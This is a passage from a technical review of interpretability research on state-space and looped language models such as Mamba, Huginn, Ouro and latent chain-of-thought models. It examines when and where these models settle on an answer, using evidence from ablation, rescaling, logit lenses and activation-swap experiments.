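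Mabrok and Zafari changed the input by adding typos, removing articles, swapping in synonyms and reordering words, then compared the new score with the original. Typos raised the score by 6.2% in the smallest model, while the changes lowered it by 2 to 7% in the model with the highest scores. They interpret the decrease as the model filtering out noise, but they did not measure whether the outputs became more or less stable. They also did not remove high-scoring and low-scoring tokens in turn and compare the effects on the answer, so no intervention has yet tested whether the score identifies the tokens that determine the answer.

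## Which directions of the hidden state carry the output?

Even when the token and layer are known, the answer can lie along any of many directions in the hidden state. In Mamba-130M, the smallest released Mamba, each layer's recurrent state has 1,536 channels of 16 entries, or 24,576 numbers, many of which may not affect the next word.

### Clusters of word sequences

In a small enough model, we can say what each region of the hidden state represents. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2023) studied state-space models on languages that follow n-gram rules in *State space models can express n-gram languages*. In a 4-gram language, the last three words determine which words can come next. One of their example sentences is "Ron woke at seven o'clock and was too upset to go back to bed". After "go back to", the next word is "sleep" or "bed" with equal probability, no matter who woke up or when.

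Their model uses the same matrices at every token:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,\text{ReLU}(h_t + b)$$

When Nandakumar and colleagues projected the states onto two dimensions, texts that ended in the same few words formed a cluster. The eigenvalues of $A$ explain why. A word $j$ tokens back contributes $A^j B x_{t-j}$ to the state. If $A$ is diagonal and its largest entry is 0.1, at most 0.1% of a word's effect remains after three more tokens, so all texts ending in "go back to" have nearly the same state. With an entry of 0.9, up to 73% would remain, and earlier words, such as those describing the sleeper's mood, would spread the cluster out without changing the correct next word.

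### Variance and relevance

Principal component analysis, a common way to choose a few dimensions for such a plot, picks the directions in which the state varies most, regardless of how the model uses them. Suppose a state has two independent entries, $p$ with a standard deviation of 10 and $q$ with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the score of some word is $0.01p + 2q$. Then $p$ accounts for 99.8% of the variance in the state, but $q$ accounts for 99% of the variance in the score. Deleting the first principal component, $p$, would leave the score almost unchanged.

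In the sentiment classifiers that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied, the direction of greatest variance lined up with the readout, because those networks had to retain little besides the sentiment. But a language model's state must hold information for predicting all later tokens. Mamba's reading vector $C_t$ also changes with the token, so a direction that has no effect on the output at one token can be decisive at the next.

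### Amplifying a bottleneck

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, selected directions in Mamba and tested them by rescaling. They worked mainly on Mamba-130M and first chose one of its 24 layers. To do this, they used stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into many parts, of which any one input uses only a few. They then calculated the entropy of the resulting attributions, which measures how evenly they are spread. It was 1.02 at layer 19, 1.19 at layer 20 and 0.92 at layer 21. They concluded that layer 20 is a bottleneck and traced much of it to the constant term in the formula for the step size $\Delta_t$. This conclusion is debatable because high entropy normally means the attributions are spread out, and their own conference slides associate low entropy with a bottleneck.

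The slides also locate the bottleneck in four larger Mamba models. It is at layer 40 in Mamba-370M, layer 41 in Mamba-790M and layer 43 in Mamba-1.4B, all of which have 48 layers, and at layer 53 of 64 in Mamba-2.8B. In all five sizes, the bottleneck is between 83% and 90% of the way through the layers.

Sen Sharma and colleagues used causal tracing to show that, in Mamba-2.8B, facts reach the last token of the prompt around layers 46 to 50. For prompts that ask for a fact, the bottleneck at layer 53 therefore comes after the answer has reached the last token.

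The next step was to choose directions within the layer. Sunku Mohan and colleagues computed the layer's implicit attention matrix, averaged it into one weight per token, and scaled these weights to lie between 0 and 1. With $\tilde{w}_t$ for the weights, they summarised each text as one vector,

$$s = \sum_t \tilde{w}_t\, h_t$$

They ran the model on a large sample of text and kept the 668 of 768 entries of $s$ that varied most from input to input, calling them delta-sensitive subspaces. "Delta" refers to the step size, but the criterion is again variance. Each "subspace" appears to be a single coordinate, since the published indices run from 0 to 767. A vector of 768 entries is as wide as the residual stream and much smaller than the recurrent state, so the method seems to act on the layer's output at each token rather than on the state it carries to the next token.

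They then set each of the 668 entries to zero in turn and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. Zeroing any one of 435 entries lowered accuracy by more than 2%, and they multiplied these entries by 5. Another 155 made little difference when zeroed, and they multiplied these by 2. They did not change the remaining 78, which had improved accuracy when zeroed.

In the conference abstract, Sunku Mohan and colleagues report that this rescaling improved performance by an average of 8.27% across five state-space models and six benchmarks, without task-specific tuning. The full paper gives the same average for seven models. For Mamba, it reports an average gain of 23.32% and a largest gain of 17.5%. These figures can both be correct only if they use different units.

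### Does a gain from rescaling show where the output is fixed?

The paper's controls make the gain hard to interpret. The table combines two of them. Sunku Mohan and colleagues amplified groups of entries in layer 20 and measured accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Separately, they removed groups of entries and measured next-token accuracy on the Pile, a large text collection.

| Group of entries | IFEval, group amplified | Pile, group removed |
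|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged model) | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Delta-sensitive | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| Random | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| High variance in the layer's output projection | 33.5% | 42.0% |

Amplifying the delta-sensitive entries did less damage than amplifying the others, but it did not improve on the unchanged model, even though the reported gain of 17.5% was on IFEval. Removing the delta-sensitive entries raised accuracy by 14.5 points. Removing layer 20 similarly raised accuracy to 77.0%, whereas removing layer 19 or 21 lowered it to about 33%. If the delta-sensitive entries carried the model's answers, removing them should have lowered accuracy, as it did when the researchers removed most of them one at a time.

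Sunku Mohan and colleagues suggest that layer 20 concentrates information too heavily and suppresses alternatives, so that both amplification and removal can help. Some of the difference may also be noise. In their tests on the Pile, accuracy was 47.0% without rescaling, 43.0% at a scaling factor of 1.5, 47.4% at 2 and 48.5% at 5, so the drop at 1.5 was larger than the gain at 5.

There is better evidence that the entries matter for facts. Disturbing them raised Mamba-130M's perplexity on all nine kinds of fact, by between 46% and about 475%. The largest increase, from 40 to 231, was on prompts about capitals. The paper's headline figure of 394.1% is the increase for only one kind of fact, a programme's original network.

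Even a reliable gain from rescaling would not show where the output is fixed. Suppose the earlier layers contribute −1.0 to the margin of the right answer over a wrong one, and layer 20 contributes +0.4. The total is −0.6, so the model answers wrongly. Multiplying layer 20's contribution by 5 raises the total to +1.0, so the model answers correctly. The rescaling shows that layer 20 can determine the output, but the earlier layers determined it in the original run.

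A state swap restricted to the selected entries would be more informative. If these entries carry the answer, copying them from a run that ends in "Paris" into one that ends in "Rome" should change the output to "Paris". Copying an equal number of random entries, scaled to change the vector by the same amount, should not. Repeating the swap at successive tokens would show when the answer begins to follow the copied entries. Accuracy alone is a poor measure here because it can stay the same while individual answers change.

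Sunku Mohan and colleagues also trained a modified model, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. It scored 95% on a long-range path-finding task, compared with 60% for Mamba-130M. But Stable-Mamba differs from Mamba in seven ways, including parallel states with different memory lengths and some sparse attention, and they did not test the changes separately. The result is therefore weak evidence about the directions in layer 20.

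### What each mode contributes

The unrolled recurrence divides the output of a state-space layer by token. One can divide it just as exactly by state entry, because the entries of a Mamba channel do not mix. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, uses this to measure how much each entry, or mode, contributes to what the layer puts out. With $g_t$ for the gate that multiplies the channel's output, mode $i$ contributes

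$$m_{t,i} = g_t\, C_{t,i}\, h_{t,i}$$

at token $t$. Deleting a set $D$ of modes changes the output by the sum of their contributions, so the squared error over a stretch of text is

$$\sum_t \Big(\sum_{i \in D} m_{t,i}\Big)^2 = \sum_{i \in D}\sum_{j \in D} G_{ij}, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_t m_{t,i}\, m_{t,j}$$

Computing the matrix $G$ takes only one pass through the text, and $G$ then gives the error from deleting any set of modes. Its off-diagonal entries measure how far modes cancel or reinforce each other. Suppose one mode contributes 3 and 3 at two tokens, and another −2.9 and −3.1. Deleting either alone causes an error of about 18, but deleting both causes only 18 + 18.02 − 36 = 0.02. Ranking modes by their individual errors would therefore rate both as important.

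Bhattacharya checked the formula by deleting modes in running models. Across 4,464 combinations of model, layer, text and number of deleted modes, the measured error typically differed from the predicted error by about one part in a million. For Mamba-2, the decomposition is exact only up to a normalisation step that mixes the modes.

The main finding is that the important modes change with the text. Bhattacharya kept 8 of the 16 modes in every channel, choosing either a fixed set with the largest average contribution over a sample of texts or a new set for each passage of 1,024 tokens. In the most affected layer of each model, choosing a new set for each passage caused 44% to 57% as much error as using the fixed set. This held for Mamba from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, for Falcon-Mamba and for Mamba-2. However, the important modes did not divide clearly by kind of text. In a pilot,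 the set changed 1.28 times as much between prose, code and technical text as within each kind, less than the factor of 1.5 that Bhattacharya had specified in advance.

To find the cause, Bhattacharya replaced one token-dependent quantity at a time with its average. In the affected layers of Mamba-130M, the tailored choice normally had 70% of the fixed choice's error. Holding the writing vector $B_t$ constant raised this to 96%, almost eliminating the advantage of tailoring. Holding the reading vector $C_t$ constant gave 84%, and holding the step size constant gave 72%. The step size has little effect because all 16 modes of a channel share it. It changes how strongly a token writes to the channel but favours one mode over another only through their different decay rates. The importance of the slowest modes changed the most, and these are also the modes that could carry an early choice through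 a long text.

Bhattacharya then measured perplexity on new text with half of the state deleted in every layer.

| Model | Full state | Fixed half | Half chosen on the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 12.38 | 14.16 | 11.84 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 6.82 | 7.43 | 6.66 |
| Falcon-Mamba (7B) | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.44 |

The last column is lower than the first only because the modes were chosen using the same tokens they were scored on. When Bhattacharya chose the modes on the first half of a passage and scored the second half, Mamba-130M's perplexity was 11.69, compared with 12.19 for the fixed set and 10.37 for the full state. The important modes can therefore change within a few hundred tokens. Choosing modes by the activity of the step size was much worse than either method, with a perplexity of 52.5 on Mamba-130M, but better than choosing at random, which gave 127. This makes the step size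 a doubtful guide to relevance, though it does not directly contradict Sunku Mohan and colleagues, who ranked entries of a layer-wide vector.

One of Bhattacharya's tests uses LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, which usually depends on text far earlier in the passage. Keeping the same half of the modes for every passage lowered Mamba-790M's accuracy from 63% to 41%, and choosing the modes separately for each passage recovered 86% of this loss. Deleting half the modes had little effect on two tests that depend less on distant text.

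A direction that is unimportant on average may still carry the answer in a particular run. The matrix $G$ doesn't identify such a direction because it sums squared output over all tokens and treats changes that favour "yes" the same as changes that favour "no". For a choice between two answers, a researcher could instead project each mode's contribution onto the residual-stream direction that separates the two answers. The contributions would still add up exactly, but they would cover only the layer's direct effect and leave out what later layers do with its output.

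### Replacing a single write

Gated DeltaNet has no fixed list of modes, since each token writes under its own key. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) learns a list from data using a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a vector by adding a few items from a large learned dictionary. In WriteSAE the items, called atoms, are matrices of the form $v w^\top$. A Gated DeltaNet token writes a matrix of the same form, a value times a key, so an atom can replace a write.

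Young trained the dictionaries on states from three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model with Gated DeltaNet layers. In the replacement test, Young removes one token's write from one head (one of the parallel memories in a layer), inserts the most active atom at its learned strength, and runs the rest of the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities move from the originals, with 0 meaning no change. For comparison, Young also deletes the write without replacing it, or replaces it with a random atom at the same strength.

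| Layer | Median KL, learned atom | Median KL, write deleted | Median KL, random atom | Learned atom closer than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned atom came closer to the original prediction than deletion did at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. In a separate test of 87 atoms, the rate averaged 89.8% per atom. A version with atoms adapted to the writes of the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 reached 88.1%.

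An atom can beat deletion without resembling the write it replaces. One had a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the actual write, yet it beat deletion in 93.3% of cases at its small learned strength. When Young scaled it up to the size of the actual write, it did 13 times more damage than deletion, so beating deletion is an easy test to pass. The principal component of the writes still does worse than the dictionary. Its cosine similarities with the writes behind three of the main atoms were −0.22, −0.05 and −0.08, which is further evidence that variance is a poor guide to which directions carry the output.

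Young also derives how a write should affect a later prediction. If one adds $v w^\top$ to the state at token $s$, the logit of a word with output vector $u$ changes at token $t$ by approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx \left(\alpha_{s+1} \cdots \alpha_t\right)\,(w^\top q_t)\,(v^\top u)$$

The product in the first bracket is how much of the write remains after decay. The second factor measures how well the current query matches the atom's key, and the third measures how strongly the retrieved value favours the word. The formula doesn't account for later tokens overwriting the same key, so it should work best when $w$ is nearly orthogonal to those tokens' keys. Across eight atoms in layer 9, it explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured changes.

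The formula did much worse when Young used it to design new writes. The chosen word's logit moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and actual sizes of the change had a correlation of only 0.16. Single writes were often too weak to change the generated text, so Young wrote the chosen direction at three consecutive tokens, at three times the size of a normal write, and checked whether the word appeared in the next 20 tokens. For words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the success rate rose from 33.3% to 100% of 300 trials. Across all four groups of words tested, it rose from 8.3% to 25.0% of 1,200 trials. Those 300 successes make up the entire 25%, so the intervention must have failed in every trial with the other three groups.

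The method also failed on a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and on another architecture, Mamba-2. In Qwen3.5-4B, atoms beat deletion in only 48% of cases, even though its dictionary reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's did. A dictionary can therefore describe a state well without isolating the writes that matter for the output. In Mamba-2, the designed writes had no effect on the generated text, and the formula did not predict the logits. Dictionaries trained from different random starting points shared fewer than 1% of their atoms, so an atom is one usable description of a write but probably not a unit the model uses.

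The replacement test is useful for studying commitment because it changes one token's contribution and leaves the rest of the state alone. However, it measures the whole next-token distribution. Finding the token that settles an answer would require swapping a token's write to the state between runs with different answers and checking whether the answer switches too.

### Reading the state as a table

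In associative recall, where the model has to return the value that followed a given key, the directions follow from the task. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, trained a simplified one-layer Mamba without gates, decay or nonlinearities. The ideal memory for this task would be a table with one row for each possible value and one column for each possible key. It would contain a 1 for every pair in the prompt and zeros elsewhere. With 1,024 tokens in the vocabulary, such a table has more than a million cells. The model compresses it into a much smaller matrix,

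$$H = \sum_n (E v_n)(\tilde{E} k_n)^\top$$

where $v_n$ and $k_n$ mark the value and key of pair $n$, and $E$ and $\tilde{E}$ map tokens to short vectors. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a space of modest dimension has room for a great many nearly orthogonal vectors, so different pairs interfere only slightly. Koren and colleagues compare the result to a hash table, a data structure that stores items at scrambled addresses.

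A trained state of this kind looks like random noise. To project it onto the vocabulary, Koren and colleagues multiplied it on one side by the weights that turn retrieved values into logits, and on the other by the weights that turn tokens into queries. This recovered an approximate copy of the full table, with the pairs from the prompt clearly visible. They used the trained weights because a model can rotate its internal coordinates without changing its output. Single entries of the state therefore have no fixed meaning, and searching for important coordinates would find nothing here.

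The compression also predicts how often recall succeeds. The correct value receives a score of about 1, plus random interference of standard deviation $\sigma$ from the other pairs. The highest score among $V$ wrong tokens is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln V}$, so the model is right with probability

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{N_f + N}{N D}$$

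where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $N_f$ the number of pairs, $D$ the embedding dimension and $N$ the number of state entries per channel. For 16 pairs, 1,024 tokens and $D = 64$, the predicted success rate is 44% at $N = 4$, 81% at $N = 8$ and 97% at $N = 16$.

Trained linear models followed this curve closely. Full Mamba models, which have gates and nonlinearities, did too after Koren and colleagues roughly halved the weight of $N_f$ to fit the data. They kept the best of several training runs at each size, so the curve describes what a model can store rather than what it usually learns. In pretrained Mamba-2 models, accuracy also fell as the number of pairs rose, but no one has shown that the formula applies to ordinary text.

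Applying this projection after every token could show when each pair enters the state. It would find an answer for every key in the prompt, and the query determines which one becomes the output. The match between the projected state and the true table shows only that the table can be read from the state. To test whether the model relies on the table in this form, one could subtract a single pair, $(E v_n)(\tilde{E} k_n)^\top$, from the state and check that the model loses this answer and keeps the others.

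### Tokens stored by size

Analyses based on modes, atoms or table cells all assume that different pieces of information lie along different directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample in GRUs trained to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks stored the tokens along shared directions and distinguished their positions by magnitude, using a different scale for each position. Larger networks did learn linear representations.

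A one-number state shows how such a code works. Let each token be +1 or −1, and let the update be $h_t = 0.1\,h_{t-1} + x_t$. After the tokens +1, −1, +1, the state is 1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91. Its sign gives the last token, +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, whose sign gives the middle token, −1. Adding 0.1 then leaves 0.01, whose sign gives the first token, +1.

A linear probe cannot recover the middle token from this state. The states with +1 in the middle lie near 1.1 and −0.9, and those with −1 lie near 0.9 and −1.1, so a single threshold classifies at most 75% of them correctly. Deleting the direction erases all three tokens, and swapping it between two runs exchanges all three. Csordás and colleagues therefore trained interventions with a learned scaling factor for each position, and used them to replace individual tokens.

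The update in this example is affine, so a state-space layer could store tokens in the same way and leave the nonlinear decoding to later layers. Limited precision would restrict how many tokens it could store. In BF16, for example, rounding would erase a fourth token at a scale of 0.001. Within those limits, the state could contain the answer even if a search for a linear subspace fails.

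## When does a model that loops before answering settle on its answer?

The recurrent models in the previous sections read a new token at every step. The models in this section are transformers that repeat part of their computation without reading anything new, so the recurrence gives them more computation per answer, not a memory of the text. Their trajectories run over these repetitions, and the question is how many it takes before the answer stops changing.

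### Two ways to loop

A depth-recurrent model applies one block of layers several times before it predicts each token. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, consists of two layers that run once (the prelude), four layers that repeat (the core) and two more that run once (the coda). With $P$, $R$ and $C$ for the three parts,

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

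where $x$ is the text and $p$ the next-token probabilities. The starting state $s_0$ is random noise, and the core receives $e$ again at every iteration. Whoever runs the model can choose the number of iterations $r$.

Ouro has no prelude or coda and repeats its whole stack of layers four times. Its training optimises the prediction after every loop, while Huginn's optimises only the prediction after the coda (Wang and Reid, 2026, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*). *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) sorts most looped language models into these two families.

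Latent chain-of-thought models loop in another way. An ordinary reasoning model writes its intermediate steps as text before it answers, whereas Coconut feeds the last layer's vector back as the next input without picking a token. Each of these latent steps adds a position to the sequence. CODI also uses a fixed number of latent steps but learns them from written reasoning. The same network trains in two modes, one that writes the steps out and one that uses latent vectors. Training pulls the latent mode's hidden vector just before the answer towards the written mode's.

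### How these trajectories differ from those over tokens

In a depth-recurrent model, the prompt stays the same throughout the loop, so the main objection to fixed-point analysis of text classifiers, that real input changes at every word, does not apply. Unlike a stack of state-space layers reading one repeated token, the loop is not built from affine updates, so it could have several fixed points for the same prompt.

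The definition of irreversible commitment is of little use here because no input arrives after the prompt. Huginn's prompt and starting noise determine the rest of the computation, so by the strict definition the output is irreversible before the first iteration. Researchers can still look for read-out commitment, or change the state partway through and see whether the answer changes.

Latent steps need separate treatment because the answer position can attend to every earlier latent step, so the newest vector does not have to contain everything the model will use. In this respect, latent steps are more like a short text that people can't read than a recurrent state.

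Whether the hidden state converges depends on the model. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) measured how far the residual stream at each iteration was from its value after 128 iterations. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model retrofitted with a loop converged quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) also found that the changes in Huginn's state and attention patterns shrink over its standard 32 iterations. When a model converges, each layer of the core settles on its own vector, so the residual stream goes through the same sequence of vectors in every iteration.

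Tokens in the same text also settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counted a token in Huginn as converged once its vector changed by less than 2% per iteration and stayed below that threshold. Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, and a token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with the number of iterations it needed.

Training can even shift computation out of the loop. *Solve the Loop* (2026) trained looped language models to reach a fixed point and then read out their predictions before the first iteration. At that point, a 140-million-parameter model already performed as well as a Parcae model of the same size did after eight iterations.

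### Two lenses on Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether Huginn works through an arithmetic problem in stages as it loops. They prompted it to answer questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" straight away and ran 16 iterations, which makes 68 layers including the prelude and coda. For 100 questions, they decoded the vector at the last position after every layer in two ways. The logit lens applies the final readout directly, and the coda lens runs the two coda layers first.

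The two lenses disagreed about the same vectors. The table shows some of the top tokens from one example.

| Vector taken after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First core layer | "5", "3", "1" | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
| Fourth core layer | "inc", "unity", "friendships" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

In every iteration, the token that the model finally predicted ranked fairly high under the logit lens after most core layers but fell far down the list after the fourth. Under the coda lens, it ranked high only after the fourth layer. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output is different because it is the input to both the next iteration and the coda. The coda normally receives vectors only from the fourth layer, so there is no reason to expect it to decode the other layers' vectors correctly.

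When the model appears to commit can therefore depend on the choice of lens and layer. A researcher who applied the logit lens once per iteration, at the end of the core, would find hardly any trace of the answer until the coda ran, but would find it within a few iterations by applying the same lens one layer earlier.

Ouro shows a similar effect of training. Wang and Reid applied the logit lens at the end of each loop. After the third of four loops, its top token matched the model's final one for up to 92% of tokens. One layer before the end of the fourth loop, the match was only 71%. So for at least a fifth of the tokens, the model's final prediction was readable after the third loop but not just before the end of the fourth. A strict definition of read-out commitment would count these tokens as uncommitted until the last layer, but more likely the vector is easy to read only where training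 made it so.

Lu and colleagues then looked for signs that Huginn calculates in stages. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works step by step should find the 6 before the 7. They took 67 questions with single-digit results that Huginn had answered correctly, and tracked the tokens for the intermediate and final results over the iterations, using each lens only at the layer where it worked best. Both tokens rose quickly in the first iterations, and the final result was generally ahead of the intermediate one. In most examples their order reversed around iteration 6, a pattern Lu and colleagues left for later work. They found little evidence of separate stages but did not rule them out, since the lenses may miss calculations that are not represented as number tokens.

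More iterations helped little on harder problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Huginn's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1% at 4 iterations to 4.9% at 32, and was 4.6% at 256. With written reasoning, accuracy was 24.9% under the same strict scoring.

### Edits that the loop undoes

An answer that a lens can read at iteration 6 may have no effect on the output. Wang and Reid tested this by adding or removing directions that represent particular concepts. In Huginn, run for 16 iterations, the edits worked only within about two iterations of where the researchers measured their effect. Editing only these last iterations was as effective as editing all of them. The content persisted through the loop, but their experiments showed that the core recomputes it from the prompt, which it receives again at each iteration.

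In Ouro, an edit had to continue through all the remaining loops, because each loop tended to rebuild the original content. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro being trained on every loop's prediction. At the end of a loop, the model turns its results into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop re-encodes them in different coordinates.

In both models, editing the early copy of an answer is therefore a poor way to change the answer. An edit at iteration 5 that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may have stopped using the edited content or restored the original.

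### When the leading answer stops changing

A loop's scores can keep moving after its answer has settled. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, worked out when this happens for multiple-choice questions. Let answer $a$ lead answer $b$ by $g_b$ at some iteration, and let $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ be the changes in their scores from then to the end. Answer $a$ finishes ahead of every rival exactly when

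$$\delta_b - \delta_a < g_b \quad \text{for every } b \neq a$$

Suppose that the scores of three answers develop as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at iteration 8 | −2.0 | −2.6 | −5.0 |
| Final score | −1.2 | −1.9 | −2.9 |
| Change | +0.8 | +0.7 | +2.1 |

A leads by 0.6 at iteration 8 and still wins, even though one of the later changes is 2.1. Much of the later change is common to all three answers, B falls slightly further behind A, and the large gain goes to C, which was too far behind to catch up. A cautious rule would treat the leader as guaranteed to win only if its lead were more than twice the largest remaining change. Twice that change is 4.2 here, so the rule would fail to detect that the answer had settled.

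Luo and Yu ran Huginn for 32 iterations and the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro for its four loops. They used 128 questions each from MMLU (school and professional subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The prompt listed the possible answers, and they scored each answer by the log-probability of its label. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often Huginn's leading answer differed from its final one and how often the leading answer was correct.

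| Iteration | MMLU, differs from final | MMLU, correct | ARC, differs from final | ARC, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 23% | 80% | 22% |
| 4 | 48% | 21% | 79% | 24% |
| 8 | 44% | 30% | 60% | 14% |
| 16 | 16% | 36% | 23% | 22% |
| 24 | 6% | 35% | 9% | 21% |
| 31 | 3% | 35% | 4% | 21% |
| 32 | 0% | 34% | 0% | 21% |

The share of answers that differed from the final one fell most between iterations 8 and 16, and a few answers changed at the last step. On ARC, the answers Huginn settled on were no better than guesses among four options, which would be correct 25% of the time. Of the 77 ARC answers that changed after iteration 8, 44 went from one wrong answer to another. Changes after iteration 16 did not improve accuracy on either test.

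These percentages are an upper limit on the share of runs that had committed. An answer that matches the final one at iteration 16 may still change and change back, as a few runs evidently did. When Luo and Yu checked iterations 8, 16 and 24, the leading answer first matched the final one at about iteration 15 on average for ARC and 12 for MMLU. Under the cautious rule, the answer would have counted as settled only at about iteration 25 for ARC and 22 for MMLU. In Ouro, the first match came after 1.8 loops on average. Averaged over the first three loops, Ouro's leading answer matched the final one in 69% of cases on MMLU and 73% on ARC.

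Huginn's later iterations overturned the leading answer more often than they would have if the same score changes had been assigned to the answers at random. Luo and Yu tested this by reassigning each set of changes to the four answers in all 24 possible orders and counting how often the leader would have survived. On ARC, the leader survived 76.5% of the time with reassigned changes and 69.5% with the actual changes. On MMLU, the figures were 82.3% and 78.1%. The comparison showed no clear difference for Ouro.

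These findings come from completed runs, in which the later changes are known, and predicting those changes during a run is harder. In a separate test on 2,704 questions, Luo and Yu watched the scores over a few iterations and stopped Huginn when its answer seemed unlikely to change. Their well-calibrated stopping rule saved between 22% and 24% of the computation, depending on how they measured the changes, even though most answers had stopped changing by halfway through the run. About 2.5% of the early answers differed from the full run's.

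### The answer format changes the result

The timing depended strongly on how Luo and Yu asked for the answer. On 32 questions from each test, they compared the label format with one that did not list the answers in the prompt. For the second format, they scored each answer by the log-probability of its full text, divided by its number of characters. The disagreement figures are averages over iterations 8, 16 and 24.

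| Test | Format | Differs from its own final answer | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Label | 34% | 8 of 32 |
| ARC | Full text | 6% | 14 of 32 |
| MMLU | Label | 36% | 10 of 32 |
| MMLU | Full text | 7% | 15 of 32 |

With full-text answers, Huginn seemed to have settled by iteration 8 in most cases. But the two formats led to the same final answer on only 10 of the 32 ARC questions and 12 of the 32 MMLU questions. In most cases, they therefore measured when Huginn settled on two different answers, rather than the timing of a single decision.

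One plausible reason is that a full-text score depends partly on how natural the wording is, which may hardly change over the loop, while choosing a label also requires the model to connect each letter with its answer. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the prompts differed as well as the scoring. The higher accuracy with full text could also be chance in a sample this small. The number of correct ARC answers also depended on how the score was adjusted for length. It fell from 14 to 9 without dividing by length, and to 11 when dividing by the number of tokens instead.

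Rounding can also make a preference look settled when it isn't. In 16-bit arithmetic, 74 of 992 steps on MMLU changed the scores of all the answers by exactly the same amount, so the preferences among them appeared not to change. No steps did this at higher precision.

### Swapping latent steps

For latent chain-of-thought, researchers have tested more directly what the intermediate vectors do. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on a task with a known intermediate value. The model reads three numbers and computes

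$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1 \pmod{50}, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

with $s_3$ as the answer. Between the prompt and the answer it has a marker that opens the latent phase, six latent steps and a marker that closes it. A probe could read $s_2$ almost perfectly at all six steps, which does not show where the model uses it.

Liang and Pan therefore paired prompts with the same $x_3$ but different values of $s_2$, so that the correct answers differed. They copied the residual stream at one position from the second prompt's run (the donor) into the first and checked whether the answer changed to match the donor's. In a separate test, they stopped the answer position from attending to any of the latent steps and markers except one, and counted how many of the model's originally correct answers stayed correct.

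| Position | Answer changed by swap | Answer became the donor's | Accuracy with only this position visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 98.7% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent step 3 | about half | – | 94% |
| Latent step 4 | – | – | 80% |
| Latent step 5 | – | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | – | 0% | 28% |
| Closing marker | – | 0% | 4% |

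The swaps show that the opening marker and the first two latent steps control the answer through the value they carry. Damage alone would have changed the answer but not turned it into the donor's. The marker must act through the steps after it, since the answer position can get almost no information directly from the marker.

Swapping step 5 almost never carried over the donor's answer, yet the model still got 47% right when only step 5 was visible. Step 5 therefore holds the value in a form the answer position can use. The swap probably fails because the answer position can still read the original value from steps 1 to 4. The result shows the point after which overwriting a single position no longer redirects the answer. It does not show that later steps have lost the value, or that changing several positions would also fail. Swapping steps 1 to 5 together, or swapping step 5 while hiding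 the earlier steps, would test these possibilities.

The swapped value is also not the answer. The last number, $x_3$, reaches the answer position from the prompt by a separate route. When Liang and Pan corrupted $x_3$, restoring clean vectors at the latent steps recovered none of the correct answers, while restoring the vector at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of them. The model therefore fixes $s_2$ at the start of the latent phase but combines it with $x_3$ only at the end, much as the LSTM in the agreement experiments stored the subject's grammatical number long before it predicted the verb.

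This sequence partly depends on the task. With four or more multiplications, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable in the latent steps. Liang and Pan explain this by how much information about earlier values each multiplication erases. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results, and 29 of the 49 possible multipliers merge values like this, so the model can do well by tracking recent values. Modulo a prime such as 41, no multiplier erases any information, so the answer depends on the entire history. Accuracy dropped sharply in this case, and the last intermediate value was no longer readable.

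### Zeroing one step at a time

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and more natural questions. They used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with six latent steps. They set one latent vector to zero, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how often the final answer changed.

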